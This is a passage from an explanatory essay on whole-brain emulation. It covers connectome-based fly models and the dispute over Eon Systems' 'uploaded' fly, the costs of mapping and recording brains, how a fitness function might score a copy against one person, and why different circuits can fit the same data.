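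They used a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs while the total steadily leaks away. Let *v* be the neuron's voltage, *V₀* its resting voltage of −52 millivolts and *g* the input from its synapses. Between spikes,

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T* and *dg/dt = −g / τ*

where *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5. When another neuron fires, *g* changes 1.8 milliseconds later, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. An excitatory neuron raises it and an inhibitory neuron lowers it. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to −52.

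Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and that prediction determined whether the model treated the neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. Every neuron in the model has the same electrical properties. Shiu and colleagues took the parameter values from earlier measurements and models, except for the effect of a single synapse, which they set themselves at 0.275 millivolts.

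Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. This result depended on the fly's actual wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100.

They also tested 106 neuron types in the part of the brain that controls feeding. For each type, they checked whether stimulating it in the model activated MN9, and whether stimulating it with light in real flies moved the proboscis.

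| | Proboscis moved in real flies | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87 percent of them. The model's performance on the 14 types that do move the proboscis is more informative, and it correctly identified 10 of those.

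Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the 106-type screen, the figure was 84 percent. The model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to mildly salty food. It also correctly predicted that this suppression would not be enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. In the grooming circuit, the model correctly predicted which of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a particular neuron, although both groups connect to it directly.

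Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting an unstimulated one has no effect. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time, and inhibiting one can let another fire. This may be why the model missed Phantom, a cell type that appears to trigger feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. The model also misjudged Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

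This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some simple reflexes, but the tests involved a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's neurons. Shiu and colleagues also tested the predictions in other flies, not in the female whose brain supplied the wiring. Their tests probably could not have distinguished her from another fly, since flies generally feed and groom in much the same way.

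### The embodied fly from Eon Systems

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

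1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or collecting dust, activate matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain, such as two that control steering and one that controls forward speed.
4. Separate programs turn those commands into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses.

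The programs that move the legs had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They also added a model of the fly's visual system, but its activity had little effect on behaviour, and they called it "somewhat 'decorative'". A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands out of its brain, far more than the demonstration used.

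### What the 91 percent measures

Andregg also wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Neither his announcement nor the company's technical account explains the figure. It almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, which Andregg cites and which reports the same percentage for a model with the same components. If so, it is the share of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that matched experiments. The model had no body then, so the figure cannot measure how accurately the virtual fly walks, grooms or eats.

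A second figure also spread. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, wrote that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, in an announcement that General_Effort reposted on a discussion site as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. This probably refers to the 101 correct answers out of 106. Gizmodo then reported, attributing the claim to Eon, that an algorithm matched the firing of the virtual neurons to that of real ones with 95 percent accuracy. The paper does not support that claim, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The confusion continued into December 2026, when Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still described the virtual body as walking and grooming "at 91% behavior accuracy".

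### What critics said about the Eon fly

Many neuroscientists objected that the simulated body produced most of the behaviour. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's fly has none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly had already produced similar behaviour without a connectome.

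Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, used a worm to illustrate the problem. Her team connected a model of the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though *C. elegans* has no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that a random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon did it.

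Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife pointed out that Brunton's team had not tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. One suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, since crawling, like walking, is rhythmic. Brunton's team also trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it chose its links by hand and reused existing walking programs. Still, the experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence that the simulated brain is realistic.

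The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation must match what happens inside the brain, including when the fly is doing nothing. The foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, also asks whether an upload carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. Eon's fly would be difficult to test that way. Its central wiring comes from one female, but its visual system is a general template and its walking programs imitate other flies.

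Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the result was not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg stood by the word "uploaded", saying in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that uploading comes in different levels. The critics have the stronger argument, because on Andregg's definition the 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body. But their main objection does not apply to the 2024 model, which had no body to hide its errors and failed when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring.

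### A map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord

A newer map could fill one of the gaps in Eon's fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain, and the full data set of more than 166,000 neurons includes the nerve cord. Modellers can therefore follow signals in one animal from the senses through the brain to the circuits that drive the legs. They would no longer need to replace the nerve cord with a ready-made walking program, but would still have to find out how strongly each neuron affects its muscles, which the wiring does not show directly.

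Within days of the announcement in September 2026, hobbyists had simulated versions of the fly's brain playing video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* lists *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Flies did not evolve to play these games, so the results mainly show that people can train or connect a network of this size to do something new. They are little evidence of whether the network works like the fly's brain.

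### The mouse and the Blue Brain Project

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS project, which produced the map, recorded activity in the tissue before slicing it. Human proofreaders have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Teams are now working on volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

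Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it, such as a 50,000-neuron section of the visual cortex. Some teams have fitted models to the responses of individual mice, but those do not cover a whole brain either.

The Blue Brain Project, which ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024, was the most ambitious attempt to simulate a rodent brain from detailed parts. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The neurons had realistic shapes and ion channels, but the project had no connectome of that tissue, so an algorithm inferred likely connections from where the neurons' branches came close together. The measurements came from many rats, so the whole model could not be checked against any single one.

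One of the eLife reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failed "mega-project" and a lesson for modellers. The reviewer argues that adding biological detail does not necessarily produce a better explanation, and that nobody knows in advance which details to measure. "Failed" is fair if the standard is a working rodent brain. But the project did show that modellers can assemble a plausible patch of cortex from incomplete data, although it could not show that the patch had the wiring of any real animal.

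### The simulation with 86 billion neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the simulation mentioned earlier, which used 14,000 graphics chips and had as many neurons as a human brain. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which works out at ten hours of computing. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

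The researchers had to guess most of the wiring. They estimated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which could show large bundles of fibres but no individual neurons. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues propose requires an accurate connectome, so the model does not qualify as an emulation, however many neurons it has.

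Unlike most of the animal models, this one was based on a particular individual. The Fudan researchers also reported that its simulated blood-oxygen signals correlated well with recordings from a resting human brain. But each point in the recordings averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, and very different circuits could produce the same signal, so the match is not evidence that the model contains the author's memories or could think.

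Maps of human wiring are much smaller. The largest covers a cubic millimetre of one woman's temporal cortex and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. Recordings of single human neurons come from small areas of hospital patients' brains. In a new project, Stanford researchers plan to collect data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

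### What a connectome costs

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100. At that price a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's. Schons calculates that keeping the total near $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

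Most of the expense of mapping a brain is proofreading, which means finding the places where the tracing software has split one neuron into pieces or joined two together. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

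In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of correct tracings to recognize the shapes of real neurons. It scores how plausible the resulting shape would be if two fragments were joined. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for an entire mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost would fall to roughly $90 million to $260 million.

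The non-profit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of proteins, which technicians can stain in different colours. With these tools and expansion microscopy, Schons thinks a first mouse connectome could take about five years and cost as little as $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts it in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies the $100 million figure by 1,000 to estimate that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, assuming today's equipment prices and nearly automatic proofreading.

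Access to the equipment is another limit. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to bring high-speed electron microscopy to other areas of biology. The project's leader, Davi Bock, runs the laboratory that took the 21 million images used to build the female fly connectome.

Storage would also be a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). The best compression methods reduce such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave more than 15 million terabytes.

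### The missing recordings

Recording neural activity is harder to scale up than mapping, because microscopes can image a preserved brain over years, but activity must be recorded in a living brain as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of any species that captured more than 90 percent of its neurons at once with enough detail to show individual spikes.

Recording of neural activity falls furthest short in large brains. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The human figure is 860,000 times what the best methods achieve in mice, and those methods require surgery and genetically altered neurons.

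Zanichelli and colleagues want to start with worms, fish and flies, where researchers can map the wiring and record the activity of the same animal. Researchers could then learn from those data how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and apply the rules to larger brains that nobody can record in full. The approach is still speculative. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even a successful human one would probably be generic. His cost estimates do not include copying a particular person's memories and personality.

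## How would a match to one person be scored?

Sebastian Seung complains in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that large brain simulations have had no clear standard of success. In 2009, after IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, called it a scam in a letter to the company. Seung thinks the letter cast doubt on Markram's work too, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that they behave like a brain, and Markram had no well-defined test to show that his did.

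Seung suggests that a "specific" Turing test could eventually judge such projects. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the specific version, the machine has to pass for one particular individual. But Seung says this test becomes useful only when a simulation is close to the real thing. Until then every attempt fails, and the failures don't show whether the modellers are heading in the right direction. Someone searching many candidates for the best match has the same problem, because they need to know which of two bad candidates is closer to the person.

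### Why fooling friends is weak evidence

In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2007) gives a precise version of the personalised Turing test mentioned earlier. A relative, friend or co-worker sits in a sealed room with a teletype linked either to the person they know or to a "digital ghost", a program built from records of that person's life. The ghost passes if it can convince whoever is in the room that it is the person. Steinhart adds that a harder version could use many expert judges, or include sound and pictures.

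Friends are poor judges, at least in short conversations. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, recruited ten groups of three students who knew each other well. In each round, one student exchanged messages with the other two for up to ten minutes. One of the two pretended to be the other, and the questioner had to work out who was real. Questioners were right in 17 of 30 rounds, a score that guessing could easily produce. Those who got it wrong were 72 percent confident on average. In the group with the closest friendships, the questioners were wrong all three times.

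The impostors in these rounds were other people, with different brains and memories, and they succeeded 13 times out of 30. Passing such a test therefore cannot show that a machine contains a copy of someone's brain.

The rules made the questioner's job harder because the players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. A longer interrogation about shared experiences would be a stronger test, but a friend could still check only the memories they share with the person.

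Language models can also imitate a person fairly well without reproducing anything inside the brain. Wellyanto and colleagues built one to imitate the study's lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues chose him over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed with a friend also imitating him, they chose the model in 7 of 10. Both samples are too small to rule out chance. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best model passed as a specific person 44 percent of the time and sometimes fooled even family members.

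The result also depends on who judges. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, asked people to rank a volunteer's real answers against imitations by several language models. Five strangers, who had read a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one model's answers to the real ones. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often.

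A judge's success rate can be turned into a score. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes

*I = 1 − |2a − 1|*

where *a* is the share of rounds in which the judge identifies the real person. A judge who does no better than a coin toss gives *a* = 0.5 and *I* = 1, and a judge who is always right gives *I* = 0. By this formula the students who impersonated their friends scored 0.87. Brunet distinguishes the average judge's result from the best judge's, which is a stricter standard. Both still measure only what the judges can detect, and a search could not ask a panel of friends to interview millions of candidates.

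### The fitness function as a formula

A fitness function has to give every candidate a number, including the bad ones. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of similarity scores:

*F(c, p) = w₁s₁(c, p) + w₂s₂(c, p) + … + wₙsₙ(c, p)*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the target person.
- *c* is a candidate.
- *n* is the number of measures, such as the wiring of a brain region, the firing rate of a group of neurons or a score on a memory test.
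- *sᵢ(c, p)* is the similarity between the candidate and the person on measure number *i*, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for exact agreement.
- *wᵢ* is the weight of that measure. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.
- *F(c, p)* is the candidate's total score, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The search then picks the candidate with the highest total:

*ĉ = arg max F(c, p)*

Here "arg max" means the value of *c* that makes *F* largest among the candidates the search considers, and *ĉ* is that value.

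Each similarity score needs its own rule for comparing two measurements. If the person takes 300 milliseconds to press a button and the candidate takes 330, one could divide the difference by the person's time and subtract the result from 1, giving 0.9. Other rules would give different scores. Every rule can use only what somebody has measured about the person, so a candidate can get anything unmeasured wrong without lowering its score.

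### Linssen and Koene's test batteries

Linssen and Koene describe a possible battery of tests in which the person and the emulation would each get a profile of scores. High fidelity would mean that the two profiles were similar overall.

Some of the tests look at activity inside the network. Linssen and Koene say there is no trivial way to compare the activity of two such complicated systems, so they suggest combining several measures:

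- how often individual neurons and groups of neurons fire;
- how the gaps between a neuron's spikes are distributed;
- how strongly the spike counts of different neurons are correlated, over short and long periods;
- which patterns of spikes recur across the network;
- how closely neurons synchronise their firing;
- how the network responds to stimuli, and how complex the response is.

These tests can reveal mistakes in the software as well as in the model. For example, time steps that are too large can make simulated neurons fire together when they shouldn't. But a difference in spikes can be hard to interpret, because researchers cannot yet generally decode what spikes mean.

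Other tests examine what the emulated person can do. Psychologists have used many of them for decades.

| Ability | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Visual memory | Benton Visual Retention Test | Remembers an abstract figure |
| Working memory | N-back | Reports when an item matches the one shown *N* steps earlier |
| Flexibility | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Changes strategy when the feedback changes |
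| Attention | Stroop test | Names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour |
| Movement | Pegboard, typing or playing an instrument | Performs a task that needs dexterity |
| Several abilities together | Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test | Adds a series of numbers while remembering the total |

Linssen and Koene also include tests of language, planning, social understanding and creativity. Someone with a specialist skill would take an aptitude test in that field. Other tests would be personalised, such as asking the emulation to recall specific memories from the person's life. Testers would have to write these questions for each person, and could mark the answers only if somebody had recorded or remembered what happened.

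As the example of dyslexia showed, a higher score is not necessarily a better match. If the person scores 70 on a reading test with an average of 100, a candidate that scores 72 is a much better match than one that scores 100. The same applies to dyscalculia, a difficulty with arithmetic, and to ordinary forgetting. Steinhart points out that a realistic ghost of a 70-year-old would not remember much of their childhood, even if the diary it was built from described it in detail. A fitness function should therefore subtract points for remembering too much as well as too little.

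Before using a test, researchers would need to check that it is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results regardless of who administers it or when. One way to check this is to split the test in two and compare the results on each half. They would also need to check that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Two tests of the same ability should give strongly correlated results. Linssen and Koene suggest running altered versions of an emulation, for instance with a different time step or less numerical precision, to provide a reference point for the scores.

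They do not offer a finished battery of tests. In their view, nobody has established which tests are necessary, which overlap or what score would be good enough. They also expect uploading to change people's personalities and goals, which would confuse any later comparison with the original. They conclude that a comprehensive battery would be "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

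### How the choice of weights can change the winner

Linssen and Koene expect different people and organisations to want different things from an emulation. In the formula, those preferences appear as weights, and changing them can change which candidate wins. Suppose a search has produced two candidates with these invented scores:

| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 0.95 | 0.70 |
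| Activity | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Candidate A has nearly all the right connections, but many of its synapses have the wrong strength, so it often behaves unlike the person. Candidate B behaves much more like the person but has many wrong connections.

A modeller who cares most about wiring might give it a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.2 each for activity and behaviour. The totals are then

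*F(A) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.83*

*F(B) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.76*

and A wins. If the modeller swaps the weights on wiring and behaviour, the totals become

*F(A) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.69*

*F(B) = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.84*

and B wins. With the weight on activity fixed at 0.2, the lead changes hands when wiring has a weight of about 0.47. Nothing about the person or the candidates has changed.

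The right weights depend on what the copy is for, so the data cannot determine them. Someone who wants an emulation in the strict sense has a reason to favour wiring, since an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal causes. The person's family might care more about behaviour, and they might not treat memory as the most important part of it. Brunet cites a survey of 248 carers of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. When carers felt that a patient had become a different person, the main reason was loss of moral character, ahead of memory loss.

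Scorers can also introduce weights without noticing. If five tests in a battery of ten depend mainly on working memory, equal weights give working memory half the total. A score of 0.9 for wiring may also represent a very different degree of success from 0.9 for behaviour, so stretching one scale has much the same effect as changing its weight.

Even within a single category, the choice of measure can change the ranking. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) used several standard similarity measures to compare artificial neural networks with recordings from monkeys doing the same kind of task. Which networks scored as most like the monkeys' brains depended on the measure.

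Another weakness of a weighted sum is that success on one measure can make up for failure on another. If personal memories have a weight of 0.1, a candidate with none of them can still score 0.9. Anyone who thinks a copy must have the person's memories would need to add a minimum score for memory, below which a candidate fails regardless of its total.

### People do not match their own earlier scores

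People often give different answers to the same question on different days. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults a long survey of their attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later. On average, people gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. We shouldn't expect a perfect copy of one of them, made on the first day, to match that person's later answers more often than their own first answers did.

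Psychologists measure this kind of stability by retest reliability, the correlation between a group's scores on two occasions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second scores were exactly predictable from the first. If a test has a reliability of 0.8, the scores of perfect copies of everyone in the group would correlate with the originals' earlier scores at about 0.8. If scores on that test have a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly a third of people would shift by more than 9.5 points between sessions. A nine-point gap between a person and an emulation would therefore be little evidence of an error.

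One remedy is to adjust for the unreliability of the scores. If *r* is the observed correlation, and *R₁* and *R₂* are the reliabilities of the person's scores and the model's, the corrected correlation is

*r′ = r / √(R₁ × R₂)*

For the perfect copies, the correction gives 0.8 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 1. Park and colleagues applied it to language models that imitated each participant using an interview and other survey answers. On questions with ordered answers, it raised the correlation between the models' answers and the participants' answers from 0.64 to 0.74.

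Without a correction, the best score can go to the wrong candidate. If a person chooses coffee on 70 percent of mornings and tea on 30 percent, with no pattern, a perfect copy's choice would match the person's on 58 percent of mornings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always chose coffee would match on 70 percent. Similarly, on the test with a reliability of 0.8, models that always produced each person's long-run average would correlate with the originals at about 0.89, compared with 0.8 for perfect copies. The correction raises both correlations to 1, which removes the false advantage, but the scores still don't distinguish the perfect copies from the models that produce averages.

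Brunet argues that a clone should instead match the range of things the person might do in a given situation, with the right probabilities. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard of success. For the coffee drinker, a tester could run the emulation many times from the same starting state and count how often it chose each drink. The tester could then treat the share of coffee choices as a forecast and square its difference from what the person did (1 for coffee, 0 for tea). The perfect copy would score better, with an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the model that always chose coffee.

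The person is harder to measure than the emulation, because nobody can return the person to the same state and ask again. Brunet accepts that researchers would have to estimate a person's range of responses from a limited number of repeats and some assumptions. For a rare situation, such as a bereavement, there may be no repeats.

### Matching this person better than other people

People have a lot in common, so a candidate can score well without resembling any particular person. In the survey by Park and colleagues, random guesses would have been right 35 percent of the time. Guessing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, without using information about any individual. The best language model that had not been specially trained on other participants' answers reached 72.8 percent.

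If 79.5 percent is the most that anyone could expect, that model achieved 92 percent of the maximum, which sounds close to a perfect match. But on the same scale the most common answer achieves 75 percent. A more informative score would start from what a generic answer can achieve:

*z = (s − b) / (t − b)*

Here *s* is the candidate's similarity to the person, *b* is the baseline similarity that a generic model or another person would achieve, and *t* is the person's similarity to themselves on a retest. A score of 0 means the candidate is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matches the person as well as they match themselves. The language model scores (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 0.67. Putting every measure on this scale would make the weights in the fitness function easier to interpret. A score well above 1 would be a warning that the candidate is more consistent than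 the person.

Park and colleagues also tested whether their models resembled individuals. A model that had only a person's demographic details, such as age and gender, matched 61 percent of that person's answers and 75 percent of the answers from a generic model that had no information about the person. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the match with the person to 73 percent and lowered the match with the generic model to 64 percent.

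Other attempts have done worse. Wellyanto and colleagues describe research by Peng and others on "digital twins", language models that were each given more than 500 of one person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they imitated.

Researchers use a similar test, called fingerprinting, on brain scans. They make a table of each person's functional connectivity, which is how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions is correlated over time. *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes* describes how Finn and colleagues compared each person's table with a set of tables from another day and picked the most similar one. This identified the right person more than 90 percent of the time when people were resting in the scanner, and between 54 and 87 percent of the time when some of the scans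 came from people doing tasks.

*Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* adapts the idea to models of people's brains. It subtracts the average correlation between models and other people's scans from the average correlation between each model and its own person's scan. Suppose one set of models has an average correlation of 0.80 with the right people's scans and 0.75 with the wrong people's, while another set has 0.70 and 0.50. The first set has the better raw match, but the second is better at telling people apart, with a difference of 0.20 rather than 0.05.

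The difference between a candidate's similarity to the person and its average similarity to other people would be a poor fitness function by itself. A candidate could raise it by exaggerating whatever is unusual about the person, as a caricature does, without becoming a better match. The average can also hide a high similarity to one other person, such as an identical twin. A candidate should therefore be highly similar to the person and more similar to them than to anyone else. Even meeting both conditions would not establish that it is a copy, because a table of functional connectivity can identify the person it came from among many others without containing their memories.

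### How a search can exploit the score

A search returns whichever candidate scores highest, and the easiest way to get a high score may not be to resemble the person. Cloos and colleagues showed how this can happen using recordings from monkeys in five experiments. They started with random numbers in place of neural activity and adjusted them step by step to increase their measured similarity to the recordings. As they did so, they checked how much information about the task the numbers contained, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

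Some measures gave similarity scores close to the maximum of 1 even when the data contained much less information about the task than the real recordings did. One was centred kernel alignment, which researchers often use to compare neural networks. It depends mainly on the few largest patterns in the activity, so data can score well while missing smaller patterns that carry important information. Similarly, if a particular memory affected only a small part of a person's brain activity, losing it might barely change the score.

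Another measure, angular Procrustes distance, was harder to satisfy. It rotates one set of data to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures how far apart they still are. In one data set, a high score on this measure guaranteed a high score on centred kernel alignment, but the reverse was not true. Choosing demanding measures would therefore close some of the gaps, but it would not supply a universal pass mark. A Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for one of the monkey data sets, while a good score for another had to be above 0.8.

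Searching through more candidates makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose a search tries a million wrong candidates, whose scores vary by chance in a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of them would score about 0.94 on average. If the correct candidate scored 0.90, the search would reject it.

The usual protection is held-out data, measurements that the modellers keep back during fitting and use only to test the result. If a candidate scored well by luck, its score on new measurements would probably fall back towards 0.70. But the protection weakens if modellers repeatedly use the same held-out data to choose between candidates, because those data then become part of the fitting.

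Held-out data also cannot reveal a fault that none of the measurements cover. If every test in the battery concerns reasoning and reaction times, new tests of the same kind will not show that the emulation lacks the person's childhood memories. Cloos and colleagues found a version of this problem with linear regression, which predicts the recordings from a weighted combination of the model's activity. Even on experimental conditions left out of the fitting, a high score did not guarantee that the data being scored represented the task as the monkey's brain did. A candidate can also match a person on every available measurement, and not by chance, yet have a different internal structure, because different brains can produce the same activity.

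## Why can different brains fit the same data?

Imagine a chain of two neurons, each of which multiplies the signal it receives by a fixed number called its gain. If the first neuron has gain *a* and the second has gain *b*, an input *x* produces the output

*y = a × b × x*

Suppose a researcher measures only the input and the output, and finds that the output is always six times the input. The two gains could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 1.5 and 4. Every pair with a product of 6 fits the data perfectly, and more measurements of the same kind would not rule out any of them.

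Different brains can fit the same data because different structures or parameter settings can produce the same activity or behaviour, which is called degeneracy. A parameter is identifiable if the available data are enough, in principle, to determine its value. For example, if the data depend only on the product of a model's gains, the product is identifiable but each gain is not.

Either of two further experiments would show which gains are correct. The researcher could record the signal between the two neurons. If an input of 1 produces a signal of 2 there, the gains are 2 and 3. Or the researcher could use stimulation to add 1 to the signal that reaches the second neuron. The output would rise by 3 if the gains are 2 and 3, and by 6 if they are 1 and 6.

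*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A model lacks structural identifiability if the experiments could not distinguish it from other candidates even with unlimited data, as when the researcher measures only the two ends of a chain. It lacks practical identifiability if the experiments are suitable but the data are too few or too noisy. More data can solve the practical problem but not the structural one, which needs a different kind of experiment.

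### The lobster's stomach rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three groups of these neurons take turns firing in bursts, in a cycle called the pyloric rhythm that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely a lobster has to tune its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm.

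They built a simplified circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third, each with a different mixture of ion channels. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, ranging from zero to a value that held the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. They then simulated every combination, which took several months.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
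|---|---|---|
| None (all circuits simulated) | 20,250,000 | 100 percent |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20 percent |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm within the normal range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2 percent |

The circuits that passed the strictest test had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses varied over the full range, from absent to very strong. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The rhythm therefore narrowed down the possible circuits only slightly.

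These 452,516 circuits fit lobsters in general, which is easier than fitting one lobster. Prinz and colleagues also picked three of the circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Matching one particular rhythm ruled out more than 99.8 percent of the circuits, but among those that remained, the strengths of most synapses still varied over the full range. A search with smaller steps between strengths would probably have found many more matches.

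In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned the evidence that real circuits vary this much, including whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. The simulations show only that different circuits could produce the rhythm, but measurements from real animals also suggest that circuits vary. According to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, ion channel expression in a single type of neuron varies two- to sixfold between individual crustaceans, although their rhythms are almost indistinguishable.

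Harder behavioural tests might not expose the differences. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or tracking a position. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths more varied. If the same is true of brain models, a fitness function based on harder tasks could bring the candidates' activity closer to the person's while leaving the synapses even less certain.

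### Recording everything, only activity or only structure

The programme for the Carboncopies Foundation's 2020 workshop, *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 6*, describes three situations that someone modelling an individual brain might face. They differ in what the modeller has measured.

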